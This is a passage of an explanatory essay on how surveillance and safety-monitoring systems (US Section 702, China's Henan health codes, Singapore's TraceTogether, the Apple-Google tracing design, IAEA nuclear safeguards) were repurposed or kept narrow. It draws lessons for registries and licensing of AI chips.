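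The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that the FISA court had already certified the programme until March 2027, and that the certification remained valid without the statute. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected. He still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies began to refuse orders.

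Court approval runs out on 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act. They would then avoid the Democratic majority that takes over in January, which would probably demand changes. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December.

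Lawmakers often add expiry dates to surveillance laws so that a power ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it. In this case the date forced a serious debate, but Congress missed the deadline and nine months of lawful collection remained. A similar clause in a law on AI chips would need to shut down the equipment as well as end the legal power, for instance by requiring officials to delete the registry on a fixed day.

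### Red codes for bank depositors

In China, officials used a pandemic health app against protesters. The app gave each resident a green, yellow or red code based on tests, travel and possible contact with infected people. Shops, stations and housing compounds checked the code at the door. A person with a red code could not use public transport or enter most buildings, and usually had to quarantine.

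In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. Depositors from across the country planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money. When they arrived and scanned a local code, their own health codes turned red, although many had recent negative tests and came from places without outbreaks. Some had not travelled and had only scanned a picture of the Zhengzhou code shared online.

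Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline commission investigated after a public outcry that even prominent nationalist commentators joined. It reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, including 446 who had come to Zhengzhou and 871 who had scanned the code from elsewhere. It said that two officials responsible for the city's pandemic controls had ordered this without authority and that three others had helped carry it out. The commission removed one of the two from his posts and demoted the other, and the three helpers received demerits. It announced no criminal charges.

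The officials needed no new equipment and no change in the law. They had a list of bank customers and could change the colour of the health code on each customer's phone, and businesses and guards all over the city enforced the result without knowing the reason. The Henan case is more worrying than the American ones because the NSA could use its database to learn whom somebody had called, but not to stop that person from boarding a train. A chip that needs a current licence is more like the health codes, because whoever controls the licence can act against the owner immediately.

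The ruling party's official account was that individuals had abused the health codes, and nobody outside the party could check it. The local government had an obvious interest in keeping the depositors away. When about a thousand of them gathered in Zhengzhou in July, men in plain clothes attacked them while uniformed police stood by. The punishments show only that the central authorities found the use of health codes embarrassing, not that they objected to stopping the protest.

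China was already a dictatorship, so the red codes did not make it one, but they show how an authoritarian state uses such a tool once it exists. The depositors mostly wanted their savings back and had not challenged the party's rule, so officials were tempted to use the system even in a local financial scandal.

### TraceTogether and its broken promise

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. When phones running the app came near each other, they exchanged temporary codes by Bluetooth and stored the codes for 25 days. The health ministry held the key that connected each code to a person. When someone tested positive, they uploaded their phone's log, and officials decoded it to find out who had been near that person.

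Singapore's ministers promised that data from the country's contact-tracing app would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were taking part, a minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already tried to do so once, in a murder case. Singapore's general law on criminal procedure lets them demand almost any data they need, and the app's data was not exempt. The minister who made the original promise said he had not been thinking of this law.

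No official had to decide to repurpose TraceTogether, because the police power was older than the app and applied automatically to any new collection of data. The same could happen to a chip registry or a cloud company's customer records unless the law that creates them expressly exempts them from ordinary police powers.

After public anger, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offences. An official who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law also confirmed that police had access, which the public had been told they would not have. The government shut the system down in early 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

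### A design with less to take

Apple and Google developed a different system in 2020, and many national health apps used it. Each phone created a new random key every day and used it to produce short codes, which changed every 10 to 20 minutes. It broadcast these codes by Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from other phones. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded its daily keys. Every other phone then downloaded the published keys, used them to reproduce the codes, and checked for matches among the codes it had stored.

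TraceTogether let the health ministry learn who had met whom. The Apple-Google system detected contact with an infected person only on the user's own phone, without identifying that person. Because there was no central record of contacts for the police to demand, even a minister who broke every promise about the system could have obtained only a list of random keys from people who had tested positive.

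This protection meant that health officials could not call a user's contacts to check that they were isolating, or study where infections happened. Britain wanted that information, so it first built a centralised app. In tests the app detected only about 4% of nearby iPhones, largely because Apple restricted what apps could do in the background. The government switched to the Apple-Google system in June 2020. Two companies had in effect decided what an elected government could collect. That protected privacy in this case, but a company with this much control could also weaken privacy in a later update.

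Some of Shavit's proposals for AI chips follow a similar principle, since inspectors would see only a fingerprint of a model. But a contact-tracing app only has to warn people, which it can do without naming anyone, while an inspector who finds an illegal training run has to identify the developer to stop it. Good design can hide the records of developers who obey the rules, but someone must be able to link a suspicious chip to its owner, and a hostile government could use that link too.

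### What a dictatorship would add

| System | Quiet widening of use | Abuse by officials | A democracy turned into a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records | Yes, to nearly all Americans' calls | None found | No |
| Section 702 | Yes, to drugs, hacking and searches for Americans | Improper searches on a large scale, with unclear intent | No |
| Henan health codes | Yes, to stopping a protest | Yes, by the official account | Not possible, as China was not a democracy |
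| TraceTogether | Yes, to a murder case | None known | No |

In all four cases surveillance was put to wider use, and abuse is on record in at least one. None is an example of the turnkey totalitarianism that Church, Binney and Snowden warned about. The phone records programme passed from President Bush to President Obama, and Section 702 has since passed to Trump, Biden and Trump again. No president in that time has used the NSA's surveillance systems to abolish elections, even during a pandemic, a riot at the Capitol and a war with Iran.

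The closest historical example comes from the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept unusually complete population registers, which recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. Germany's invasion in 1940 ended Dutch democracy, and the occupiers took over the existing registers and used them to help find Jews. In 1943 members of the resistance attacked Amsterdam's registry to destroy the cards. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died, the highest share in western Europe. Historians also point to other causes of the high death rate, including the kind of occupation government the Germans imposed.

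That example supports a more modest version of the warning, which is that a surveillance system may do little to bring a tyrant to power but still make the tyrant far more effective afterwards. Anyone assessing AI monitoring would then need to ask what a tyrant could do in the first month of rule with a registry, a remote switch or a list of researchers.

### Scandals that people remember

These four cases became well known because something went wrong. Dozens of countries had contact-tracing apps during the pandemic, and an app that a government used as promised and then deleted would have drawn little attention. The cases therefore show that officials can repurpose safety systems, but not how often they do. Estimating that would require a list of such systems compiled without regard to what happened to them, and no such list appears to exist.

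Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides cases of misuse. Without Edward Snowden's leaks, the public might still believe that the phone records programme followed the law as written. Victims rarely know that an official has looked them up, and a government that had used surveillance to establish a dictatorship would not publish oversight reports about it.

The absence of a converted democracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Leaving out China, there are three systems here that a ruler could have used to end competitive elections, if one counts Singapore's as competitive. Even if somebody had picked them at random, finding no conversions among n systems would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as

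1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three systems, that is 63%. It would take about 100 systems without a conversion to bring the figure down to 3%. The real rate is probably far below 63%, since democracies do not collapse that often, but three cases are too few to tell us how far below.

### Monitoring materials instead of people

Nuclear safeguards are the best example of intrusive monitoring that has stayed close to its purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear sites for more than sixty years, and now checks that governments in over 180 countries do not divert material to weapons. A plant's operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock:

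missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but it measures 598 kg, so 2 kg is missing. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the loss would call for an explanation but could be a measuring error. Accounts alone are not enough at the largest plants, because a 1% error on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and take samples.

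The IAEA's monitoring covers a fairly small group of people at roughly 1,300 sites, and its files list kilograms, containers and serial numbers. Workers at those sites accept cameras and background checks that don't apply to people living nearby. No government is known to have turned the system into surveillance of its population, and it is hard to see how one could, because most of the data has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, friends or movements.

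The safeguards did widen after inspectors missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, and discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement, which countries may choose to join. It gives inspectors access to more buildings, lets them look for traces of undeclared work and requires governments to report some research. The additional information the agency asked for was about the nuclear industry rather than the public.

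Inspections can still serve other aims. In the 1990s a separate United Nations commission searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes, and American officials later acknowledged that US intelligence had used its work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. The eavesdropping targeted a foreign state rather than a population, but governments that refuse foreign inspectors in AI data centres will probably cite this case.

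Nuclear monitoring has stayed narrow largely because households have no use for plutonium, making it takes large plants, and its radiation helps inspectors find it. Data-centre AI chips share some of these traits, so a registry of only their serial numbers and locations would resemble nuclear accounting fairly closely. That would no longer be true if the registry covered gaming cards, because it would then also list their owners' home addresses.
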